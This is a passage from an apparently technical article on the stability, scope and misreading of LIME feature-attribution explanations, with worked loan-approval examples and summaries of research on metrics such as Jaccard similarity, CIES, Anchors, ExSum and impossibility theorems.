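Here it is 0.2540/0.2541, or 0.9996, which looks like near-perfect stability. But a user who sees three reasons gets income, debt and age from the first run and income, debt and tenure from the second. The Jaccard similarity compares such lists by dividing the number of features they share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

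$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two of the four features appear in both lists, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.5. It would be 1 for the top two features or for all four, so a developer should calculate it for the number of reasons the interface shows.

The Jaccard similarity ignores the size, order and sign of the weights. If a run changed the income weight from 0.40 to −0.40 and left the others alone, the top-three lists would still match, although the main reason for approval had become the main reason against it. The cosine similarity would drop to −0.26. However, cosine similarity ignores overall scale, so it stays at 1 if a second run halves every weight.

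In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed two indices for use together. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the number of features two runs share, divided by the number of features in each explanation and averaged over every pair of runs. For the two runs above, the VSI is 2/3, or 67%, while the Jaccard similarity is 50%. Because the two formulas give different percentages for the same lists, a developer who compares published figures has to know which formula was used.

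The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) assesses whether a feature's weights in different runs are statistically equal. To compute it, Visani and colleagues derive the distribution of the feature's weight in each run and use it to build a confidence interval.

Statistically equal weights may still be far apart. If one run gives 0.10 ± 0.15 and another gives 0.30 ± 0.15, the intervals overlap, but a reader would take 0.30 as a much stronger reason. The derivation also assumes that the surrogate's errors are random and normally distributed, but in LIME they mostly reflect the shape of the model. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) themselves note in *OptiLIME* that the outputs contain no noise, because every copy lies exactly on the model's surface.

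For input stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a local Lipschitz estimate. It divides the change in the explanation by the change in the case, and takes the largest ratio found near the case:

$$\text{Lip}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions for case $x$, and $x'$ is a nearby case. A low value means that small changes to the case lead to small changes in the explanation. No fixed threshold separates good values from bad ones, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the estimate to compare methods. In 2018 they found that LIME's explanations can be stable for linear models but are not always stable for non-linear ones.

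Re-run noise can dominate this estimate when two applicants are very similar, because the estimate divides by the distance between them. The two runs in the table differ by a distance of 0.014. If they had come from two applicants 0.1 apart, the ratio would be 0.14, but for applicants 0.001 apart it would be 14. The noise is the same in both cases, but the second ratio makes the explanation look extremely sensitive to the input. A developer needs to reduce the re-run noise, or at least measure it, before interpreting the estimate.

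### Where the noise comes from

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for tabular data, LIME's attributions approach fixed values as the number of perturbed copies grows. These values depend only on the model and the settings. Each real run uses a limited number of copies, so its attributions differ somewhat from these values.

The typical size of this error falls with the square root of the number of copies, so halving the error takes four times as many copies. Suppose the fixed values for age and tenure are 0.05 and 0.04, and 5,000 copies leave each with an independent, normally distributed error of typical size 0.01. The next table shows how often a run would rank age and tenure in the wrong order.

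| Copies | Typical error of each weight | Chance that tenure outranks age |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 24% |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 8% |
| 80,000 | 0.0025 | 0.2% |

Income and debt would almost never change places with either of them, because the gaps in weight are much larger. Most of the visible instability therefore occurs near the end of the list, where features with similar weights can replace one another in the last place.

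For *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one test case from breast cancer data. The model was a random forest of 500 trees, and each run used 1,000 copies and produced an explanation with five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and even those changed order. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) reported a stability of 0.997 for ordinary LIME on breast cancer data. The experiments aren't directly comparable because the 2026 paper explained a neural network. It also measured stability with cosine similarity, which can be close to 1 even when the last two features change from run to run.

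Close competition between features is more likely when a model has many of them. Visani and colleagues trained a credit-scoring model on 100 variables and found that LIME gave almost all of them small and nearly equal weights. They attribute this to the kernel, which LIME calculates over all the columns before it selects any features. With so many columns, every copy is about equally far from the case, so the weighting no longer favours nearby copies.

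Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, separated sampling noise from the effect of the settings. They created data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide the cases into six groups. Each group had its own rule, based on three features, for setting the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group. In several groups, LIME mostly selected the features that the tree used to divide the cases and missed the ones that mattered within the case's own group.

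When Zhang and colleagues drew the copies for one of these groups from a range one-tenth as wide, LIME recovered the three local features. The forest had evidently learned the local rule, but the default sampling was too wide to show it. Drawing more copies at the default width would have made LIME return the wrong list more consistently.

Zhang and colleagues list variation in credibility from case to case as a third source of uncertainty. In a test with newsgroup posts, 100 runs on one post consistently named sensible words such as "crypto", while the explanation for another post named uninformative words. This isn't a failure of stability, because the classifier may really use the uninformative words, as the classifier that relied on "Posting" did.

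### More copies, statistical tests and intervals

The obvious remedy is to use more copies, but the developer can't tell in advance how many a case needs. Zhou and colleagues' method, S-LIME, decides this during the run. Features enter the explanation one at a time, and at each step the method picks the feature most strongly correlated with whatever the surrogate hasn't yet explained. S-LIME then tests whether the best candidate would still beat the runner-up on a fresh sample. If the result is too uncertain, it increases the number of copies from $n$ to

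$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

and starts again. $Z_p$ is the gap between the two candidates, measured in units of its sampling error, and $Z_\alpha$ is the gap that the test demands, which is 1.645 at the 5% level. If 1,000 copies give a gap of 0.5, S-LIME asks for 1,000 × (1.645/0.5)², or about 10,800.

Adding more copies can't separate two features that matter equally. If the developer asks for only one of the two tied conditions in the loan example, S-LIME will keep adding copies until it reaches a maximum set by Zhou and colleagues, then pick a feature without testing. It is better to show both conditions, since the tie is a fact about the model and the instability comes from the developer's limit of one reason.

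Bayesian versions of LIME treat each weight as uncertain. Knab and colleagues describe BayLIME, which uses Bayesian regression and lets the developer add prior knowledge about the weights to make them more stable. A separate method, BayesLIME, reports a range of plausible values for each weight. With the typical errors assumed above for 5,000 copies, age might have a range of 0.03 to 0.07 and tenure one of 0.02 to 0.06. These ranges overlap, so readers have no good basis for ranking one feature above the other.

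Such an interval covers sampling error but not error from a badly chosen kernel or a surrogate of the wrong shape. As the sample grows, the interval shrinks around the fixed value, whether or not that value describes the model well. Using prior knowledge adds another risk because a wrong prior biases the explanation, as Bouyahia and Kalogeratos mention in their list of LIME variants. If the prior is strong enough, the explanation will be the same in every run because the model's outputs hardly affect it.

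Fixing the random seed is an easy way to show the loan officer the same three reasons each time, and it lets an auditor reproduce them. But the applicant's third reason is still age with one seed and tenure with another, and now nobody will notice. A fixed seed is useful for keeping records and for comparing two versions of a model on the same perturbed copies, but the developer has to vary the seed to measure stability.

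Other methods avoid random sampling. DLIME, which Visani and colleagues discuss, groups similar training cases and fits the surrogate to real cases near the one being explained, so repeated runs give the same explanation. In regions with few training cases, however, the surrogate may have too little data to approximate the model well, and repeating the run won't reveal the problem.

### Why a closer fit costs stability

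A narrower kernel usually improves the fit to a curved model, but it gives most copies almost no weight, so fewer of them influence the result. A standard formula for the effective number of copies is $(\sum_i \pi_i)^2 / \sum_i \pi_i^2$, where $\pi_i$ is the weight of copy $i$. The next table applies this formula to ten on/off features, each removed with probability one half, using the kernel from the 2016 paper and Euclidean distance.

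| Kernel width | Effective copies out of 5,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 4,290 |
| 1 | about 720 |
| 0.5 | about 7 |

At a width of 0.5, the developer still makes 5,000 calls to the model, but the surrogate depends on a handful of copies that happen to be nearly unchanged, and a second run will draw a different handful. With the default settings for a table of ten columns, about 4,900 of the 5,000 copies count. The defaults therefore make the explanation more stable but the local fit less close.

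Tan, Tian and Li (2023) prove a bound in *GLIME* that is consistent with this. A number of copies proportional to both $1/\epsilon^2$ and $e^{4/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width, is enough to bring LIME's weights within a distance $\epsilon$ of their fixed values. Halving the width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the second factor by about 163,000. The bound covers the worst case, and real explanations may need far fewer copies.

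GLIME reduces this problem by sampling close to the case from the start, as HF-LIME and LEMON do. In the example with ten features and a width of 0.5, a sampler that followed the kernel would remove each feature 1.8% of the time, so each feature would be missing from about 90 of the 5,000 copies. That is much better than seven effective copies in total, although a wider neighbourhood would still give more information about each feature.

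The OptiLIME paper measured the trade-off in 2020. Visani, Bagli and Chesani started with a curve that has one input, where the surrogate is visible as a straight line touching the curve. At every point they explained, the CSI rose and the surrogate's $R^2$ fell as they widened the kernel. In their method, the developer chooses a target $R^2$, such as 0.9, and a search finds the widest kernel that still reaches it, which should give the most stable explanation that fits well enough.

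They also applied OptiLIME to a model that predicts the risk of death within twenty years, trained on the medical records of 14,407 people. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. A clinician comparing the two patients would need to know that OptiLIME set a different kernel width for each, which could account for some of the difference.

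The target also has the same limits as $R^2$, since the misleading surrogate in the loan example would have met it. The relationship between width and fit depends on the model. A linear model has a perfect linear surrogate at any width, so widening the kernel doesn't worsen the fit. The argument from curvature assumes a smooth surface, which tree-based models don't have.

Input stability involves a similar trade-off. *C-LIME*, a version of LIME for continuous features, draws its copies from a normal distribution around the case. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that C-LIME's explanations have a Lipschitz constant of at most the model's steepest slope divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the copies. Halving the spread doubles this limit. The limit also rises with the model's steepest slope, so an explanation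 may vary more between neighbouring cases simply because the model's output does.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) changed the surrogate instead of the kernel. Their method, NDT-LIME, replaces LIME's usual linear surrogate with a neural decision tree, whose yes/no splits are made gradual so that training can adjust them all together. They used both surrogates to explain a neural network with four hidden layers on each of eight datasets. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between repeated runs, and fidelity as the surrogate's $R^2$. Four of the datasets show the range of results.

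| Dataset | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.297 | 0.960 |
| Digits | 0.980 | 0.816 | 0.243 | 0.577 |
| Diabetes | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.886 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.865 | 0.713 |

The linear surrogate was more stable on all eight datasets, but the neural tree fitted better on seven and worse only on Ames Housing. On California Housing the trade-off looks worthwhile, since the neural tree improved the fit from poor to excellent with a small loss of stability.

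Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some variation between runs may help find the most faithful explanation. A developer could benefit by running the method many times and comparing the fits, but a user who sees a single run is exposed to the variation without that benefit.

They also prove that the neural tree's slopes change smoothly as the input changes, and present this as a form of input stability. But the proof applies to a single fitted tree, while LIME fits a new surrogate for each case, so two neighbouring cases could get quite different trees. Their experiment is more informative because it compares each explanation with those of the two nearest real cases. The neural tree's explanations were more alike than the linear surrogate's on only four of the eight datasets.

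### CIES, a stability index for business data

The Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES), which Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, proposed, measures input stability under the small errors that business records contain. A reported income may be a few per cent out because of rounding, for example. The index adds random noise to the numerical features of a case, explains each noisy version and compares the attributions with the originals:

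$$\text{CIES}(x) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j\,\overline{|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x')|}}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right)$$

The bar stands for the average over the noisy versions $x'$. The weight $w_j$ is proportional to 1 for the most important feature, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. A score of 1 means that the attributions didn't change. If the two runs on the loan applicant had come from an original case and one noisy version, the score would be 0.99, because the swap affects only the two features with the lowest weights. A user who reads three reasons would still see one of them change.

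Văduva and colleagues used data on customers leaving a telephone company, credit risk and employees leaving their jobs. For each, they trained four tree-based models, took 100 test cases and made 20 copies of each case with noise of about 3% added to each value. Most of their results are for SHAP, but they also scored LIME. The scores below are for the employee data.

| Model | CIES with SHAP | CIES with LIME |
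|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.961 | 0.652 |
| Random forest | 0.936 | 0.745 |
| LightGBM | 0.936 | 0.524 |
| XGBoost | 0.808 | 0.669 |

LIME's stability scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.83 and were lower than SHAP's for all four models on all three datasets. The ranking of the models also changed on the employee data, where CatBoost went from first under SHAP to third under LIME, and LightGBM went from a tie for second to last, although Văduva and colleagues write that the comparison between models stays the same. A developer who plans to show LIME explanations therefore can't use SHAP scores to choose the most stable model.

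Some of LIME's shortfall may come from its random sampling. LIME draws a new sample for each noisy version of the case, so its attributions would differ even if the case had stayed the same. Running LIME repeatedly on the unchanged case and calculating the same score would show how much of the shortfall comes from sampling.

The index also falls when the explanation changes for a good reason. For random forests, the correlation between CIES and the stability of the model's output was 0.72, which means much of the index reflects how smooth the model is. For the other three models, the correlation was between 0.33 and 0.44. Văduva and colleagues argue that a manager will distrust inconsistent explanations whatever their cause. But if 3% noise really changes how the model scores an employee, the manager would not be able to tell from an explanation that stayed the same.

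The index separates the four models more when features are weighted equally than when they are weighted by rank. The models' average scores range from 0.766 to 0.899 with equal weights and from 0.848 to 0.927 with rank weighting. Văduva and colleagues claim that rank weighting makes the index better at telling models apart, but their significance tests show only that it produces higher scores.

The researchers also trained each model a second time after adding artificial examples of the rarer outcome, a common way to help a model recognise it. For LightGBM on the employee data, the average CIES with SHAP fell from 0.936 to 0.700, while accuracy rose from 0.864 to 0.874. Individual employees' scores after retraining ranged from 0 to 0.89, so some explanations were much less stable than the average suggests.

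### Stable but wrong

A method that ignored the model and returned "income, debt, age" with the same weights for every applicant would pass every test above. Its Jaccard and cosine similarities would be 1, its Lipschitz estimate 0 and its CIES 1.

LIME can produce stable attributions that are uninformative or misleading. The OptiLIME paper shows that with a narrow kernel, the ridge penalty in LIME's default fit can outweigh the fitting errors and pull the attributions towards zero. Attributions near zero in every run are stable but reveal little about the model. Garreau and von Luxburg found that for models that divide the cases into regions, as decision trees do, LIME's attributions contain misleading artefacts even with unlimited perturbed copies, so sampling more makes the artefacts easier to reproduce without removing them.

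A close fit does not guarantee stability either. In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene ran LIME 30 times on each of three network traffic records per model, with 5,000 copies per run. When one decision tree was the surrogate for another, the $R^2$ was almost 1 with normally distributed copies, but the Jaccard similarity of the top ten features between runs was only 0.71, or about eight shared features out of ten. One likely reason is that the surrogate needed fewer than ten features to match the model, so chance filled the remaining places. With so few records, the study shows that a close fit can occur with unstable features, but it can't show how often this happens.

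Researchers can also confuse stability with correctness when they interpret their results. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that scores the risk of reoffending, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two high-risk defendants. Race, age, previous offences, juvenile felonies and days in jail came up consistently for both. The researchers called the explanations trustworthy because of this consistency between runs and between defendants. But in their experiment with artificial data, sampling too widely had also produced the same features for different cases, and those features were wrong for some of the cases. Repeating the COMPAS runs with narrower sampling would show whether the five features matter for these two defendants or only for the forest as a whole.

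## Scope: how far a local explanation applies

The scope of an explanation is the set of cases and questions for which it holds. Even if a LIME explanation matches the model closely and stays the same on every run, a loan officer can still apply it to the wrong applicant or draw the wrong conclusion from it. An officer who reads "steady income +0.47" needs to know which other applicants the number applies to, and whether it describes the effect of this applicant losing a steady income or an average effect over many different applicants.

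LIME's output includes neither piece of information. The kernel determines which copies count, but the bar chart shows only features and weights. In a table, a label such as "income between 30,000 and 45,000" names only the applicant's own bin, though readers may mistake it for the range over which the explanation applies. The weight beside it may not hold for everyone in that bin.

### One applicant, several correct attributions

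In the loan example, removing one condition lowers the score by 0.6 if the other condition holds and by 0.1 if it doesn't. If $w$ is the kernel's weight for a copy with one condition removed, LIME's attribution for each condition is

$$b = \frac{0.6 + 0.1\,w}{1 + w}, \qquad w = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$$

The next table refits the surrogate at several kernel widths.

| Kernel width $\sigma$ | Weight $w$ | Attribution of each condition | $R^2$ |
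|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| All copies equal | 1 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

As the kernel width shrinks, the attribution approaches 0.60, the drop in this applicant's score if one condition failed and the other still held. With equal weights, it is 0.35, the average drop when half of applicants meet the other condition. Both correctly answer questions someone might ask. The 0.47 is also correct, but it is the average drop when 73% of applicants meet the other condition, and that percentage comes from the kernel, not from any real group of applicants.

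The width also affects which other applicants the number fits. Suppose a second applicant has a steady income, high debt and a score of 0.3. Losing the income would lower that score by only 0.1, so the first applicant's 0.60 is badly wrong for the second. With equal weights, both applicants get 0.35 for steady income, which applies to more people but isn't the actual drop for either.

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) calls "local" a loose term, because closeness can mean geometric distance, similarity of meaning or whatever else the user chooses. Poyiadzi, Renard and Laugel (2021) argue in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* that the neighbourhood defines what a surrogate explains. A developer would therefore have to decide what question the explanation should answer before setting the neighbourhood's width, but LIME's default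 settings fix the width regardless of the question.

### Placing the neighbourhood at the decision boundary

A loan officer often wants to know why the model approved an applicant instead of refusing, and the answer depends on where the decision changes. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argue that the surrogate should describe the nearest part of the decision boundary, so the copies used to fit it should come from there.

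Laugel and colleagues trained a random forest to separate two interlocking crescents of points and used LIME to explain its predictions for three of them. The forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point, but LIME's three lines had similar slopes. LIME fits each line to altered copies drawn from the whole dataset, and Laugel and colleagues conclude that features that matter everywhere hide those that matter only near the case being explained. In a decision tree, for instance, a split near the root affects almost every case, while one near a leaf affects only a few.

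Their method searches outwards from the case until it finds a point that the model puts in the other class. It then draws points evenly from a sphere around that point and fits the surrogate to them. To score a surrogate, they drew fresh points close to the original case and computed the AUC, the chance that the surrogate ranks a random point from one class above a random point from the other. Guessing scores 0.5.

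On data about credit card defaults, LIME scored 0.67 with its default kernel width and 0.70 with a narrower width tuned for the dataset, while the boundary method scored 0.85. On a set of tennis matches, narrowing the kernel lowered LIME's score from 0.85 to 0.83, and the boundary method scored 0.98. Khadka and colleagues used a related idea for ABLE in 2025.

The AUC is undefined when all the test points fall in one class, and Laugel and colleagues warn that a small sphere may not reach the decision boundary. Their scores are therefore most informative for cases near the boundary. For an applicant far from it, the nearest refused applicant may differ in many ways, and a surrogate fitted around that refused applicant may give little information about the original applicant's score.

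An explanation centred on the boundary also depends on the lender's cut-off. If the lender approves scores of 0.40 or more, the applicant in the loan example would be refused if either condition no longer held. With a cut-off of 0.25, the applicant would be refused only if both no longer held. Changing the cut-off from 0.40 to 0.25 would therefore require a different explanation, even though the model stayed the same.

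### Anchors: a rule with a measured reach

LIME's inventors published Anchors in 2018. It explains a case with a rule instead of weights. An anchor is a set of conditions that the case meets and that nearly always give the same decision, whatever the other features are. An early version of the idea appears in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), where one anchor is the single condition "education no higher than high school". Two numbers describe the reach of an anchor $A$ for a case $x$:

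$$\text{precision}(A) = P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ meets } A\bigr), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P(z \text{ meets } A)$$

Here $f$ gives the model's decision. Precision is the share of altered copies that get the same decision as the case, counting only copies that meet the rule. Coverage is the share of all altered copies that meet the rule. *MAnchors* (2025) defines the task as finding the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold with high probability. The default threshold is 0.95. Because the algorithm can only estimate precision from samples, it uses most of its calls to the model on the candidate rules that are hardest to tell apart.

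Suppose that half of all applicants have a steady income, half have low debt, the two are independent and the cut-off is 0.40. For an approved applicant, "steady income" alone has a precision of 50%, so it does not guarantee approval. "Steady income and low debt" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 25%. For an applicant who meets neither condition, "no steady income" guarantees refusal and covers 50% of applicants.

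The loan officer now knows which applicants each rule describes. But the refused applicant might conclude from the anchor that finding a steady job would lead to approval, when it would raise the score only to 0.3. The anchor guarantees refusal only for people without a steady income, so the applicant can't use it to predict the decision for someone who has one.

Coverage can also be too low for a rule to be much use beyond the original case. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) reports relatively high coverage for Anchors on decision trees and random forests, but not on LightGBM, a more complex tree-based model. For text, calculating coverage takes a lot of computation and may require documents that aren't available when the model runs. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default code therefore looks for the shortest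 rule instead.

Precision has the same weakness as LIME's $R^2$, because it depends on how the method makes its altered copies. *GANchors* (2019) points out that the altered images in the original method do not resemble the model's training images. So 95% precision on such copies doesn't mean that 95% of real cases meeting the rule get the same decision.

### ExSum: scoring a general claim

People also form general claims from local explanations without any rule from the method. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, propose writing such a claim down as a rule and testing it on other explanations. A rule states which features it applies to and the range in which their attributions should fall. It gets three scores:

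- Coverage is the share of all features in the data, such as the words in a set of reviews, to which the rule applies.
- Validity is the share of those features whose attributions fall in the stated range.
- Sharpness is roughly one minus the chance that an attribution picked at random from the whole dataset falls in the range. A vague rule with a wide range has low sharpness.

The paper's main example is a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. In one review, SHAP gave the word "memorable" an attribution of 0.48, on a scale from −1 to 1. A reader might conclude that words at least as positive as "memorable" get at least 0.48. That rule covers 1.6% of the words and has a sharpness of 99.8%, but its validity is only 3.1%. Raising the validity to about 90% requires widening the range to between −0.01 and 1, which lowers the sharpness to 28.6%. The rule then means little more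 than that positive words rarely count against a review.

They also tested LIME on a model that decides whether two questions have the same meaning. Using 500 question pairs, they wrote eleven rules that together covered every word. On about 40,000 other pairs, 90.0% of LIME's attributions fell in the predicted ranges. The sharpness was 29.1%, so a random attribution would have fallen in the range about 71% of the time. After about three hours of work on the rules, with software to tune the ranges, they could predict LIME's attributions only somewhat better than chance.

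ExSum compares a rule with the attributions, not with the model. If LIME consistently assigns importance to the wrong features, a rule that describes those attributions can have high validity and still describe the model incorrectly.

### Using a few explanations to judge the whole model

Ribeiro and colleagues accept that one explanation is not enough to judge a whole model, so they propose SP-LIME (SP stands for "submodular pick"), which selects a few cases for a person to read. It first runs LIME on every case in a set. It then calculates each feature's overall importance by adding up the feature's absolute weights across all cases and taking the square root of the sum. The first case it picks is the one whose explanation contains the features with the highest total importance. It then keeps adding the case that contributes the most importance not yet covered, until it reaches the number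 of cases the person is willing to read. The selected cases always cover at least 63% of the importance that the best possible selection would cover.

Suppose LIME gives applicant A +0.4 for income and +0.3 for debt, applicant B −0.5 for income and +0.2 for debt, and applicant C +0.3 for tenure. If SP-LIME can select only two cases, it picks either A or B and then C. It treats A and B as duplicates because their explanations contain the same features and it ignores the signs of the weights. Someone who reads only A and C would not learn that income counts against some applicants.

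In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME by asking people recruited online to choose between two newsgroup classifiers. One was the classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". The other, which the researchers trained after removing many such words, was less accurate on the original posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but more accurate on other web pages about religion (69.0% against 57.3%). Participants read explanations of six posts, and each explanation showed up to six words. They were good at identifying the classifier that would do better on new pages, and they did better when SP-LIME chose the posts than when the posts were chosen at random.

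A few explanations can support that kind of judgement because one example is enough to show that a model sometimes uses a bad feature, provided the attribution is correct. It takes much more evidence to show that a model usually relies on a feature, or never does.

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah tested such general claims on the film reviews, again with SHAP attributions. They simulated a reader who sees 1, 10 or 30 explanations and assumes that later attributions will fall within the middle 90% of those seen so far. The next table shows how often that assumption was right for strongly positive words and for stop words, such as "the" and "of".

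| Explanations read | Positive words, random pick | Positive words, submodular pick | Stop words, random pick | Stop words, submodular pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 63% | 73% | 63% |
| 10 | 75% | 78% | 84% | 72% |
| 30 | 82% | 88% | 86% | 82% |

The figures for 30 explanations look respectable partly because the ranges had become very wide. For positive words under submodular pick, the words the rule describes had attributions within the range 88% of the time, but a random attribution would have fallen within it 83% of the time (a sharpness of 17%). In the other three columns, the difference was 8 to 11 percentage points.

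Submodular pick did worse than random pick for stop words because it favours variety, which under-represents common words. It is useful for finding unusual features, but a developer who wants to know what the model typically does needs a random sample. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah did not run this comparison on LIME's attributions. LIME's extra sampling noise is no reason to expect narrower ranges.

### What an attribution doesn't establish

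An attribution describes the model, so even a correct one may not identify a cause in the world. Suppose recorded income includes a regional allowance that has no bearing on repayment, and a second column lists the allowance separately. A good model will subtract the allowance from income. LIME would then correctly give a large allowance a negative attribution, although people with large allowances repay just as reliably as anyone else. A loan officer who took the allowance for a sign of risk would misjudge these applicants.

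An attribution also does not give the effect of a large change. In the loan example, an officer who adds up the two attributions will expect the score to fall by 0.93 if the applicant loses both conditions, but it falls by 0.70. The same explanation understates the effect of losing a single condition, so no single correction would fix both errors.

A model may use a feature that the explanation doesn't list. The developer's limit on the number of features may have excluded it, as happened to "low debt" when the loan explanation was limited to one condition. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that a feature that matters greatly overall may matter little near a particular case. If gender is missing from one applicant's explanation, it may still affect other applicants, or it may affect this one through a related column such as job title. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah argue that a claim about fairness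 needs a whole population of cases. To test a claim about gender, the developer can change the recorded gender for many applicants and count how many decisions change, although this won't detect an effect that works through job title.

### The impossibility results

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on what anyone can infer from the attributions of methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions and a baseline output add up to the model's output for the case, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the case.

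"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" shows that, for complete and linear attribution methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, inferring the model's behaviour from the attributions can be no better than random guessing. The result requires only that the class of possible models be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

For example, suppose a model's only feature is income, its average score is 0.5, and this applicant scores 0.7. Completeness requires SHAP to give income an attribution of +0.2, whatever the model does at other incomes. A slightly higher income might raise the score in one such model and lower it in another. Both models produce the same attribution, so the applicant can't use it to tell whether earning more would help.

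The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that SHAP misleads people about every model. A developer who knows that scores always rise with income can rule out the second model.

LIME's attributions in the loan example show that it isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but that doesn't make LIME reliable.

LIME's default bins can create the same ambiguity. Two models might have the same average score in every income bin, but within the applicant's bin, the score might rise with income in one model and fall in the other. LIME would give the same explanation for both, apart from sampling noise. Without bins, a narrow kernel could distinguish the models, but the explanations would be less stable.

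Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then querying the model directly, which can work better than an attribution method. For example, a developer can check whether an applicant would still get a loan with 10% less income by changing the income and running the model once. By default, LIME runs the model 5,000 times to produce an explanation, which may still not answer the question.

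## How people misread an explanation of one recommendation

Readers can misread even a faithful, stable explanation by using it to answer a question it doesn't address. A better-fitting surrogate won't prevent this. Five such mistakes matter most when an explanation accompanies a single recommendation.

### Five misreadings

Some readers treat the reasons for one case as the model's general rule. In the loan example, an officer may apply the first applicant's "steady income +0.47" to the second applicant, who has high debt and scores 0.3. The officer would then expect the score to fall to −0.17 if the income stopped, but the model would give 0.2.

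Readers also mistake attributions for causes in the world. Suppose a hospital's model predicts which patients will return within a month, and an explanation lists "home visits by a nurse" as raising one patient's risk. The hospital sends nurses to its sickest patients, so the visits are a sign of illness. A manager who cancelled them to lower the risk would harm the patient. *EUCA* (2021), a study of the explanations that end users want, reports that one participant assumed a causal relationship in a health example and set her priorities by it, saying "you could target the biggest factors".

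People can also read an explanation as advice on how to change the outcome. Suppose an applicant has no steady income and high debt. The model's score is 0.2, and the lender refuses anyone below 0.40. With the kernel from the loan example, LIME gives "no steady income −0.23" and "high debt −0.23". The applicant may conclude that a steady job would lift the score to 0.43 and secure the loan, but it would lift the score only to 0.3. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* proposes a measure called prescriptivity for how well an explanation works as a recipe for changing the model's classification.

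Users may also take a list of sensible reasons as proof that the recommendation is right. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) uses SHAP to explain how a neural network classified two electrical grid readings as "fault" or "no fault". For both readings, SHAP's attributions take the score from a base value of 0.445 to about 0, meaning no fault. The network was right about only one of them. The attributions account for the output equally well in both cases, so an engineer couldn't use them to tell which classification was wrong.

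The last misreading is to assume that the model didn't use a feature because the explanation doesn't list it. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, showed people a SHAP explanation of a heart disease prediction as a bulleted list. The list included only features with a SHAP value above zero, which would hide any feature that lowered the predicted risk. The answer key counted only the listed features as important to the model, so a participant who correctly picked a feature that had lowered the risk would have lost marks.

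### Misreading explanations that are exactly right

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They used two models that anyone can inspect, a logistic regression and a decision tree, so every explanation was exactly faithful and any error had to come from the reader. Both models predicted the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). The logistic regression used seven measurements and the decision tree used three.

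The 200 participants were online workers in the United Kingdom, and 79% of them reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each saw four types of explanation for one of the two models:

- Feature importance is a bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall.
- A decision surface is a map of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary and the rest stay fixed.
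- A counterfactual is the smallest change to a person's measurements that would reverse the prediction.
- The model architecture is the tree or equation itself.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement, but the right answer to the other was always "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart showed that glucose was the most important feature, but not whether raising BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, because its bars didn't show the direction of each feature's effect.

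| Explanation | Right about what it shows | Right about what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures were calculated from the study's regression coefficients, treated as those of a logistic regression. The same calculation reproduces the first column. Random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time, so on three of the four explanations people did worse than chance at recognising what they couldn't know.

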